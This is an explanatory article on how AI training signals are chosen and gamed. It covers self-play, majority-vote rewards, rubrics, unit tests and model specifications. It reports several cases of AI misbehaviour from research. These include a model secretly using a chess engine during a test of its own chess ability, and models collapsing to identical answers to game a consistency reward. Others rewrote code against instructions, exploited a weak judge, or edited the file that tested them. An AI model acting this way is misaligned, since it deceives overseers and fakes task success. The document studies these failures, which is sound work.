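Hoang repeated an experiment by Dean Valentine. The prompt described the task to the model, Astra, as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess", meant to measure whether it could beat the best chess algorithms. Only a win would score. Astra could run programs on the computer, including Stockfish, a strong chess engine. In all 20 runs, Astra used Stockfish to choose its moves and never mentioned the engine in its final output. It won 19 games and drew one.

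This looks like reward hacking if "your ability" means what the model can work out by itself. Hoang noticed that the phrase could also include the tools available to the model, especially for a model trained to use tools. He therefore linked the phrase to a short file that defined "your own ability" as the capacity to perform a task through one's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The file didn't mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra read the definition at the start of all five runs, never used the engine, and lost every game.

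Hoang then tried 41 shorter wordings three times each and ran the five most promising ten more times. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" in the prompt, with no separate file, reduced engine use to one game in ten. A linked file containing only the words "Own reasoning" reduced it to none in ten, while a file with the words "Your own knowledge" left it at three in ten.

One person ran this small experiment on one model and one task. The difference between 20 out of 20 and none out of five is far too large to be due to chance, but five runs are too few to show that engine use had stopped. Even if Astra still used the engine in 40% of runs, there would be about an 8% chance of seeing no use in five.

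The results show that the wording strongly affected what Astra did, so the original test is weaker evidence of deliberate cheating than it first appeared. They don't show that Astra had misunderstood the original prompt. It may have understood that the testers wanted its own moves and used the engine anyway until a definition made the rule harder to ignore, which would produce the same results. Its silence about the engine is consistent with concealment, but also with a model that treated using a tool as normal. Hoang accepts that a test of chess ability reasonably implies that the player should choose the moves. He asks only that testers distinguish failing to infer an unstated rule from knowingly breaking a stated one.

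The distinction matters less to someone who has to rely on the system. In a comment on the post, Brendan Long objected that Hoang could try every phrasing and see which one worked, whereas a user with a practical task needs to know beforehand that the model will do what they meant.

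## Practice without an outside judge

A program that learns chess by playing against itself doesn't need a carefully worded instruction, because the rules already define a win. Programs trained this way play chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) better than any person. Language models can also practise on their own outputs, but few of the tasks people give them come with a rule that defines success.

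### How self-play works

AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and a neural network with random parameters. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe the loop it then repeats:

1. Given a position, the network produces a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 and 1, which estimates how the game will end for the player to move.
2. Before each move, the program searches ahead. It spends most of its visits on moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions, and some on moves it has hardly tried.
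3. It plays a move that the search visited often, and carries on until the rules end the game and determine the winner.
4. Every position in the game gets a label, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost.
5. Training moves the network's values towards these labels, and its move probabilities towards the visit counts from the search. The updated network then plays the next games.

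The visit counts come from the program's own evaluations after further search. The labels come from outside the program, because the rules of the game determine the result regardless of those evaluations. If the program overrates some kind of position, it will lose games from there, and the labels will record the losses.

The rules give a result only for finished games, though. Suppose White reaches a winning position, then blunders and loses. The position gets the label −1, although White would have won with good play. Such labels are common early in training, when both sides play badly. They become rarer as play improves, and the more accurate labels improve play further.

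### Missed moves in a solved game

This loop can fail in the game of Nim. Two players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Mathematicians have known the perfect strategy since 1901. It depends on how many 1s are in each column when the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another. If every column has an even number of 1s, the player to move will lose against good play. Otherwise that player can win by always leaving an even number of 1s in every column.

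Heaps of 1, 3 and 5 are 001, 011 and 101 in binary, so each column has an odd number of 1s. Taking three counters from the heap of 5 leaves 1, 3 and 2, or 001, 011 and 010, so each column now has an even number of 1s.

Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The first five heaps began with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, the sixth with 11 and the seventh with 13. They could then check how often each network correctly judged who was winning.

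| Heaps | Possible positions | Correct judgements of who is winning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

Guessing would score 50%. With seven heaps, the network's top-ranked move was also barely better than a random one. The network's rating against earlier versions of itself still rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. A program can beat its earlier versions without finding the best moves, because those versions miss them too.

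Even the five-heap program missed the winning move in some positions. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest heap. The network gave a 97.4% probability to taking eight, and a search with more than four million simulations still failed to find the winning move.

Two control experiments suggest that the difficulty lies in learning to tell odd from even. When Zhou and Riis replaced the five-heap network with lookup tables that store each position separately, the program chose the best move about twice as often. They also changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. Under these rules, the best strategy is to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds. In ordinary Nim, hiding a single heap can leave no clue about who is ahead, whereas part of a chessboard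 still gives some idea.

Zhou and Riis trained one type of network with 50 to 100 search simulations per move, and they leave open whether another AlphaZero-style program could master Nim. But their network failed to learn the rule behind the results of its games, even though the target in Nim is as well defined as a target can be and every finished game had a correct winner.

### Rewarding the most common answer

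Checking a language model's answer to a mathematics problem requires knowing the correct answer. When nobody has it, *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote instead. The model answers the same question many times, and its most common final answer becomes the label. Answers that match the label earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0.

Whether this helps depends on how often the model is right to begin with. Take a question with two possible answers, and suppose that the model gives the correct one with probability p, independently each time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard formula for the probability that the majority is correct. For nine votes, it adds up the chances of getting five or more correct answers:

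P(majority correct) = Σ C(9, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the nine votes are correct. With p = 0.6 the result is about 0.73, and with p = 0.4 it is about 0.27. Voting makes a model that is usually right more reliable, and it makes a model that is usually wrong worse.

The nine votes can also serve as a verifier to mark a tenth answer. At p = 0.6, the vote passes 73% of correct answers and 27% of wrong ones. At p = 0.4, it passes 27% of correct answers and 73% of wrong ones. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, training makes whichever kind of answer passes at the higher rate more common, so on the second question it will make the wrong answer more common.

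*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong label. Either the model's most likely answer is wrong, or it is right but lost the vote by chance. Sampling more votes reduces the chance errors but doesn't help when the most likely answer is wrong.

Most mathematics problems have many possible answers, so the correct one can win the vote even when most answers are wrong, as long as the mistakes are scattered. The vote picks a wrong answer when the model usually makes the same mistake. In *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers had a small model make 64 attempts at each problem in MATH-500, a standard problem set. The answers it gave often were mostly right and those it gave rarely were mostly wrong, but the ones in between were a mix of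 right and wrong.

### Self-improvement as sharpening

*Mind the Gap*, by Song and colleagues, gives one explanation of how a model can learn from its own judgement. The model may be better at recognising good answers than at producing them. The *generation–verification gap* is the average quality of the answers the model selects using its own judgement, minus the average quality of its answers before selection. For the question with p = 0.6, selection by a vote of nine gives a gap of 0.73 − 0.6 = 0.13. For the other question, the gap is −0.13. A model with a positive gap can train on the answers it selects.

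Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement as *sharpening*. The model shifts probability toward answers it already rates highly, so it can give on its first attempt an answer it would otherwise have found only by generating many and choosing among them.

Suppose a test has 100 questions with two possible answers each. The model answers 70 of them correctly 60% of the time and the other 30 correctly 40% of the time, for an average score of 54%. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its score rises to 70%, even though nobody has told it which answers are correct. But it now gets the other 30 questions wrong every time.

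*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on the majority vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Rewarding the model for varied answers only partly protects against this. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a variety bonus that treats all answers alike can keep the correct answer among the samples but can't move it ahead of a more common wrong one.

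In this simple picture, a model can score no higher than the share of questions for which its most common answer was already correct, unless what it learns on one question helps with another.

### Experiments with majority votes

Zuo and colleagues trained models on the test questions themselves, without the answers. They sampled 64 answers per question for the majority vote and trained on 32 of them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. The gains in mathematics have held up in later work. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) reports an average gain of 20.4 points from majority-vote training across seven models and five benchmarks.

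On AIME, the vote initially picked the correct answer for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain that the model's wrong answers varied widely, so even when the label was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly received no reward. The 92% figure overstates how useful the rewards were. If a model is right about 13% of the time, a verifier that rejected every answer would be right 87% of the time but would give the model nothing to learn from. Whenever the label is wrong, the method also rewards only wrong answers.

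The final AIME score of 40.2% is close to that initial 37%, roughly as sharpening predicts. But on AMC, another set of competition problems, a smaller model finished more than 20 points above the initial voting score. Zuo and colleagues take this as evidence that better answers produced better labels, which improved the answers again.

Some of the gain may simply have come from the smaller model learning to finish its answers within the limit of 3,072 tokens (words or pieces of words). On the easiest problems in MATH-500, it started at 25.9%, below its 36.3% on problems of medium difficulty. As its score on the easiest problems rose to 71.2%, its average answer shrank from about 2,340 tokens to about 620. On the hardest problems, its score rose only from 22.3% to 39.2%.

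These runs were fairly short. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used much the same reward but trained for longer on larger sets of problems. At each step, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave 32 answers to each of 16 problems. The researchers tested it on competition problems it hadn't trained on. With two of the three training sets, its best score matched that of a model trained with correct answers. With the third, DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems, its score kept pace with that model's at first, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed.

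The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model then responded to almost every question with an essentially random string of tokens followed by the same final answer. This is a pure case of reward hacking, because the reward measured how well the model's answers matched each other, and identical answers match perfectly.

*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports the same rise and decline, and found that leaving out the wrong labels kept training stable. This shows that the wrong labels cause the decline, but a developer needs the correct answers to identify them.

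Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers.
- They took all the labels from the original model, so that the labels could no longer move with the policy. Training became much more stable, with about the same performance.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which considerably delayed the collapse. Choosing the problems on which the model agreed with itself most often worked too, and that requires no correct answers.

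The second remedy stops rewarding the model for drifting towards the same answer to every question, but the labels still contain the original model's mistakes. Other researchers have built safeguards that activate when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that the reward in these methods still depends on the model's own answers.

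### When the model also writes the questions

In these experiments, people still supplied the problems. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, had one model play both sides of a game. As the Challenger it writes requests, and as the Solver it answers them. Training rewards the Solver for scoring high and the Challenger for writing requests on which the Solver scores low, so the requests should get harder as the answers improve.

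The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, and used another model to compare its answers before and after training. The trained model won 40.6% of the comparisons. Because ties were allowed, the original model would win only about a third of comparisons with itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning on an existing collection of instructions reached 40.9%, so training on requests the model wrote itself worked about as well.

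A separate reward model produced the scores, however, so the Solver had an outside judge. "Data-free" describes only the requests. With a different reward model, the Solver learned to answer most requests in Python, regardless of whether they required code.

To prevent this, Kuba and colleagues added a second score. The original model rated each exchange on seven yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the response answered the core of the question. They borrowed the idea from the *self-rewarding* models that Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2024, which train on scores they give their own answers. Kuba and colleagues say that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. The self-given score only supplemented the reward model's, so the result doesn't show that a model can rely on its own ratings alone.

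Harder requests aren't always better for practice, because they may be impossible to fulfil or grade. In chess, by contrast, a stronger opponent is still playing the same game. After 1,000 rounds, the Challenger asked for instructions to build a submarine that could dive to 100 metres using a 12-litre scuba tank.

*Self-Play By Analogy*, a forum post, argues that language is a poor subject for self-play because, unlike chess, it has no clear rules or clear condition for success. Isolated groups of speakers develop dialects, and people who agree with one another tend to become more extreme when they talk. The author expects a model talking to itself to drift in the same way. The post offers no experiment, and the majority-vote results count partly against it, since those models improved considerably before they got worse.

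### Random and wrong rewards that raised scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics with several kinds of reward, including some unrelated to the correct answer, and compared the resulting scores on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own majority answer | 27.1 |
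| An answer that matched a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Any answer, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward ought to do nothing on average. In the simplest update from the first section, if the reward has the same average c for every answer a, the average change is

αc Σ π(a) ∇ ln π(a) = αc ∇ Σ π(a) = 0

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Something other than the reward must have pushed the model in a useful direction.

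*Spurious Rewards* attributes the push toward what the model already does often to *clipping*, a feature of GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to its lower limit of 0.72 but can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. Clipping therefore limits only decreases in that token's probability, so the model's frequent outputs become more frequent.

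One such habit for Qwen was working through a problem by writing code without running it. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that the share of answers using code rose from about 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards, and that accuracy rose with it. On this reading, training drew out an ability the model already had. Llama and OLMo2, two other families of models, improved little or got worse with random rewards.

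Other researchers suspect that Qwen had seen the test problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, cites a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Another study in the review found that the clipping effect was too small to carry a useful signal. It also found gains in models outside the Qwen family and attributed them to the strength of the starting model. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, and the review leaves the question open.

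The gains may also look larger than they are. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained to reason better should at least beat the untrained model when that model is given a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the mathematics problems with random tokens and trained a model on random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded the tokens. The rewards carried no information in either case, so the difference must have come from how the model responded to the instruction. This fits the idea that random rewards can reinforce useful behaviour that a prompt happens to bring out.

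These results qualify the argument in the first section. Training can bring a system closer to a target even when the signal doesn't track the target, if the update strengthens existing habits that happen to be good. But a developer can't count on this. Random rewards strengthened useful habits in Qwen but did little for Llama, and nobody could have predicted this difference from the rewards.

### Where outside information can come from

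A model can have an outside judge without any person looking at its answers. Shafayat and colleagues mention a system in which a language model invents programming problems, solves them and trains on the results, while a computer runs the code to check the solutions. If a program prints 13, a prediction of 12 is wrong however many times the model repeats it. Similarly, a proof checker tests each step of mathematics written in a formal language against the rules of logic, and rejects a false step every time the model produces it.

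The physical world also provides an outside check on a learning system. A robot will drop a mug if its grip is wrong, however confident it is in that grip. *Self-Play By Analogy* ends by suggesting that self-play could work for language models once their ideas "can bump up against the world".

Markets provide a slower check. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on gwern.net, describes a company as a fast learning process inside a slower one. Managers use forecasts and internal targets, which give quick feedback but may be badly wrong. Bankruptcy is much harder to dispute, but it is a single yes-or-no result after years of trading and perhaps billions of decisions, and it doesn't show which of them mattered. The essay describes the same arrangement in evolution, where survival and reproduction check what animals learn during their lives.

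Each of these judges can settle only one question. Running a program shows what it prints, which may not be what the user needed, and a profit shows only that people paid. But a little outside information can help a lot when the model already does most things right. Shafayat and colleagues needed correct answers to only 1% of the problems, or about 174, to decide when to stop training on DAPO.

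## Ways of writing down what counts as correct

An outside judge needs a standard, which developers can supply in many forms, from a single number that a program compares with the model's answer to a long document in ordinary English. Exact standards are easy to apply but suit few tasks. Developers can use looser ones for almost any task, but these leave more to the grader's judgment.

### Exact answers and unit tests

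The simplest method is to write down a question and its correct answer, in a form that a program can compare with the model's answer. The program gives a score of 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to explain how to reach the answer, so the method takes little work wherever an answer key already exists.

When the reward depends only on the final answer, training reinforces whatever reasoning came before a correct answer, even if the answer was a lucky guess. A model that guesses on questions with four options will be right a quarter of the time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of grading criteria for language models, describes methods that also grade the steps of a solution, to catch bad reasoning that leads to a correct answer.

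For code, developers use *unit tests*, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results. Suppose a developer wants a function that finds the median of a list and writes three tests: [3, 1, 2] should give 2, [5] should give 5, and [9, 7, 8] should give 8. A program that sorts the list and returns the middle item passes all three, and so does a program that only stores the three answers. But the first fails on lists with an even number of items, such as [1, 2, 3, 4], whose median is 2.5, and the second fails on nearly every list other than the three tested.

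Passing correct tests is necessary for a program to be correct, but it is sufficient only if the tests would catch every possible fault, which three tests can't do. Faulty tests, which turn up in widely used benchmarks, can also reject correct programs. If the developer adds a test that the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] should be 2.5, it will reject a program that returns 2, the lower of the two middle values, which is also an accepted convention. The request didn't mention a convention, so whoever wrote the test chose one.

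Tests also check only a program's results. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used unit tests as the only reward to train a model to fix bugs in Python programs. The model learned to rewrite the programs from scratch, despite instructions not to. The new code passed the tests, but a programmer who wanted one bug fixed would have had to read a whole new program.

All-or-nothing rewards also make hard problems slow to learn. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and makes 16 attempts, all 16 will fail about 85% of the time. Under GRPO, the model then learns nothing from that problem, since no answer did better than the others. Rewarding the share of tests passed gives the model something to learn from, but also rewards programs that handle only the easy inputs.

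### Formal proofs

Unlike a test, which covers one input, a proof can cover all of them. To use proofs as a target, a person writes a statement in a formal language such as Lean, the model writes a proof, and a proof checker accepts or rejects it. Such checkers usually rely on a small core program that many people have examined, so they very rarely accept an invalid proof, and persuasive writing has no effect on them. The developer still has to reject proofs that use a placeholder for a missing step or add their own assumptions, since Lean allows both.

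A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the person meant. Suppose the person wants a program that sorts lists and writes, "For every input list, the output is in ascending order." A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is short and valid. The person also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Together, those two requirements define sorting, but most specifications are longer, and it is harder to tell when they are complete.

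Translating a problem into a formal language can introduce mistakes. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. The statement "a − b + b = a" is therefore false for natural numbers, because 3 − 5 + 5 equals 5. This kind of mistake can be noticed because a false statement can't be proved. Contradictory assumptions are harder to notice, because they make any conclusion trivial to prove. If a model both translates the problems and proves them, training may favour translations that are easy to prove over faithful ones.

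A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, which may be many times longer. The larger obstacle is that few requests can be stated formally. For example, nobody knows how to express in a formal language such as Lean that a letter of condolence is kind.

### Scoring an answer with a rubric

For requests like that, developers increasingly write rubrics, whose criteria a person or model can check one at a time. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

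score = (w₁c₁ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + … + wₖ)

An exact-match reward is the special case with a single criterion.

Suppose someone asks for a quick dinner recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and a developer has written four criteria for the answer. One model offers pasta with almond pesto and opens with a warning that nut allergies can be serious. Another offers an omelette and mentions that it contains no nuts, but leaves out the cooking time.

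| Criterion | Weight | Almond pesto | Omelette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists ingredients with quantities | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the steps in order | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| States the cooking time | 2 | Yes | No |
| Mentions the nut allergy | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Score | | 100% | 80% |

The grader applied every criterion correctly but gave full marks to a dish that could put the friend with the nut allergy in hospital. Nobody had written down that the recipe must not contain nuts, perhaps because it seemed too obvious.

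The developer can add that as a fifth criterion, but its weight determines which recipe scores higher. With a weight of 1, the pesto scores 91% and the omelette 82%. With a weight of 5, the omelette scores 87% and the pesto 67%. The omelette loses 2 points for the missing cooking time, so the new criterion needs a weight above 2 to put it first. A developer who would never accept the pesto could instead give a score of zero to any answer that fails the criterion.

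Rubrics used in training have similar problems. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a chemistry question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. The answer is ethanol. Under the weights used in training, that conclusion is worth 1 point out of 5.3. Another 0.7 points are for explaining the effect of "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers" carried over from the question.

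### Results from training on rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the rubrics, usually from a reference answer, with 7 to 20 criteria for each question. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on about 20,000 medical questions or a similar number of science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, the judge checked each criterion and a formula added up the points. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The second version did best overall, even though it leaves the judge to decide how much each criterion counts.

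Gunjal and colleagues tested the medical models on HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 conversations about health. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria. In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues used the single-rating version of the rubric reward to train on some of the HealthBench questions, then tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used to rate answers in training | HealthBench score |
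|---|---|
| The question alone | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Most of the improvement came with the reference answer. A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer did barely better than a reference answer with no rubric. The physicians' knowledge seems to have mattered more than whether they wrote the criteria themselves. In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", worked less well than criteria written for each question.

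These scores may be inflated, because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the final test. A model that had learned to satisfy that judge would do well on both. The science results are more reassuring because they come from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test whose answers are either right or wrong. Rubric training beat a plain 1-to-10 rating there by up to 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

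### When a model learns to satisfy the judge

Some of the same researchers later investigated this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). They trained a similar model using either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, as the judge. A panel of three newer models from different companies then checked the judge's verdicts. On answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The stronger judge agreed on 92% of both.

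Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly credited by the judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the apparent progress came from exploiting the judge's errors. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

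The medical model's HealthBench score followed the same pattern. It peaked at step 200 under the weak judge and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but was still rising under the strong judge when training ended.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer only implied, or accepted a remark on roughly the right topic as if it met the criterion. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* lists flattery and long-windedness among other tricks that work on such judges.

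A developer can watch for this by grading the same answers with a second judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does so every 20 steps, on questions unlike those in training, and counts the criteria that the training judge credits but the stronger second judge rejects. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that requires fewer resources. They put the rubric into the model's prompt, collected its answers, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks while the model is learning to meet the rubric's criteria. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, while the training judge's score gave no such warning.

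### Gaming a rubric under a good judge

A better judge would not have helped with the almond pesto, and Mahmoud and colleagues found the same difficulty on a larger scale in the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it graded with the rubric, but it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it compared them without a rubric.

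After training, the model's answers scored about one point higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 points lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness. The answers were longer and made more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. In the rubrics that the researchers analysed, about 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% depended on the answer being true or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

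These are single training runs, and every judge in them is a language model. On individual criteria, the panel agreed with human experts about as well as human experts agree with each other, but its overall preferences could still differ from a doctor's. The researchers also didn't test whether rebalancing the rubrics would have prevented the decline. Gunjal and colleagues had tried something similar by removing the criteria that warn against particular mistakes, and the score was 37.2% with or without them. They suspect that the model writing the rubrics was bad at guessing which mistakes to warn against.

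Such criteria may be easier to write once the mistakes are known. Chen and colleagues describe a system that adds negative criteria during training whenever the model finds a new way to exploit the existing ones. Another system pairs the rubric with a test that runs the code, so an answer that satisfies only the rubric gets no reward.

### How far to trust a rubric

Much of the evidence in Chen and colleagues' survey is less favorable to rubrics than their claim that rubrics are "structurally superior" to a single overall score. In one study, giving GPT-4o carelessly generated rubrics lowered its accuracy in choosing the better of two answers from 55.6% to 42.9%. In another, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones raised judges' accuracy by an average of 27%. The model-written rubrics tended to focus on format and length and leave out whether an answer was feasible or safe.

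Researchers used legal experts' judgements to rank legal work in two ways, by rubric scores and by comparing pieces two at a time. They then measured how well each ranking matched the real order of quality, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Pairwise comparison scored 0.908 and the rubrics scored 0.150. The experts could evidently recognise good work even when they couldn't break its quality down into separate points.

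The survey also cites a theorem that for any fixed, finite set of criteria there is some true reward that the rubric's scores fail to predict at all. The recipe rubric shows roughly why, since its four yes-or-no criteria can produce at most 16 patterns of ticks, and two recipes with the same pattern get the same score however much they differ. But the theorem only establishes that such a reward exists. Once the rubric includes a criterion about nuts, it may measure something quite close to what the person cooking dinner wants.

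In practice, rubrics also stop separating better answers from worse ones as the answers improve. Once every attempt meets every criterion, all the scores are 100% and GRPO has no differences to learn from. Some developers therefore keep writing new criteria by comparing the model's latest answers with earlier ones. People grading by hand also change their criteria as they see more outputs, though without planning to.

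Good rubrics are also expensive. One benchmark of long expert tasks needed more than ten hours of an expert's time for each task.

### Checks combined with human demonstrations

Some qualities are easier to show than to describe. A programmer may struggle to define a tidy bug fix but can supply thousands of examples. Damani and colleagues combine such examples with an automatic check, using the check for the qualities they can test and the examples for the rest.

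Alongside the policy they train a second model, the *discriminator*, which estimates the probability that an output came from the examples and not from the policy. If the output fails the check, the reward is 0. If it passes, the reward is the discriminator's estimate, D:

reward = (1 if the output passes, otherwise 0) × D

This is a *gated* reward, because the output earns nothing for style until it passes the check. For outputs with a given feature, a perfect discriminator would give

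D = h / (h + m)

where h is how often the feature appears in the human examples and m is how often it appears in the model's outputs. If the two are equally common, D is 0.5. In one experiment on writing stories, about 10% of the human stories had an ominous tone, but more than 50% of the stories from a model trained without the discriminator did. At 50%, a discriminator that looked only at tone would give an ominous story 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or about 0.17. As the model writes fewer ominous stories, D rises again, so the pressure is towards the human mixture of tones and not towards banning one.

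Multiplying the two parts can favor honest attempts where adding them would favor cheating. Suppose a model's honest attempts at a puzzle succeed 20% of the time, but it can cheat and pass the check every time. Suppose also that D is 0.5 for honest attempts and close to 0 for cheating. If the developer adds the two parts, honest attempts earn 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 on average and cheating earns about 1. If the developer multiplies them, honest attempts earn 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 on average and cheating earns almost nothing.

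Damani and colleagues tried the gated reward on three tasks:

- In bug fixing, accuracy on 500 test problems rose from 50% to 65%, about as much as with unit tests alone, while the size of the edits stayed close to that of human fixes.
- In story writing, where a language model compared each story with a human one, the share of wins rose from 2% to 22%. Training on the judge's verdict alone won slightly more often, but its stories were less varied, and about 30% of them were overwritten.
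- In an arithmetic puzzle where the model could edit the file that tested its answer, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, and the model cheated about 1% of the time.

In the puzzle, models trained on the check without the discriminator cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty for moving away from their starting point. The penalty works token by token, and a cheating answer can share most of its tokens with an honest one, whereas the discriminator evaluates the whole output. With the gated reward, cheating briefly increased around step 30 and then fell, which Damani and colleagues attribute to the discriminator learning to recognise cheating once it became common.

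That result is encouraging but depends on the examples. Another language model wrote the puzzle demonstrations, and about 10% of them involved cheating too. By the formula above, a perfect discriminator would not penalize cheating that was no more common than in the demonstrations, so a developer can't count on a cheating rate as low as 1%. The method also copies any fault that the examples share. For example, human bug fixes may be small because the programmer was in a hurry.

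Somebody also has to choose the discriminator's input. When the input was whole stories, the discriminator relied mainly on their length, and the length of the model's stories fluctuated during training. Using short summaries of plot, style and tone instead made training steadier. The examples also can't replace the check. Models trained on the discriminator's estimate alone learned to make small edits without fixing more bugs.

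### Written behaviour specifications

A company whose chatbot answers any request can't write a rubric for each one in advance, but it can write a general description of how the model should behave. *How we teach AI models* (Robinson, 2026), a short introduction for general readers, describes this as writing down "our version of the 'correct' behavior", which the company then uses to train and test the model.

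OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. It covers how models should handle conflicting instructions, risky situations and sensitive topics, and it sets default standards of honesty, style and personality. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call it a "north star" and say that OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems to bring them closer to it. The Spec is therefore a target, and OpenAI doesn't claim that its models already follow all of it. The company also revises the Spec as people find cases it should have covered.

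*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. Anthropic published it in January 2026 to replace a document from 2023. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026) reports that Claude had struggled to apply the old instructions to situations they didn't mention. The new version explains the reasons behind its principles, and Anthropic hopes this will help Claude apply them to unfamiliar cases. It keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping anyone make biological weapons.

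A developer has to turn a document like this into training data before it can affect what a model learns. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026), Anthropic uses the constitution to generate example conversations, rankings of possible responses and guidance for particular scenarios. Training on an example conversation makes similar responses more likely. A ranking works like the human comparisons described in the first section, except that the document supplies the standard. The person or model applying the document therefore has a large influence on the training signal, especially where principles conflict or none quite fits.

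### Conflicts and gaps in the Model Spec

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases systematically. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph stating that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its computing costs, with no caveats.

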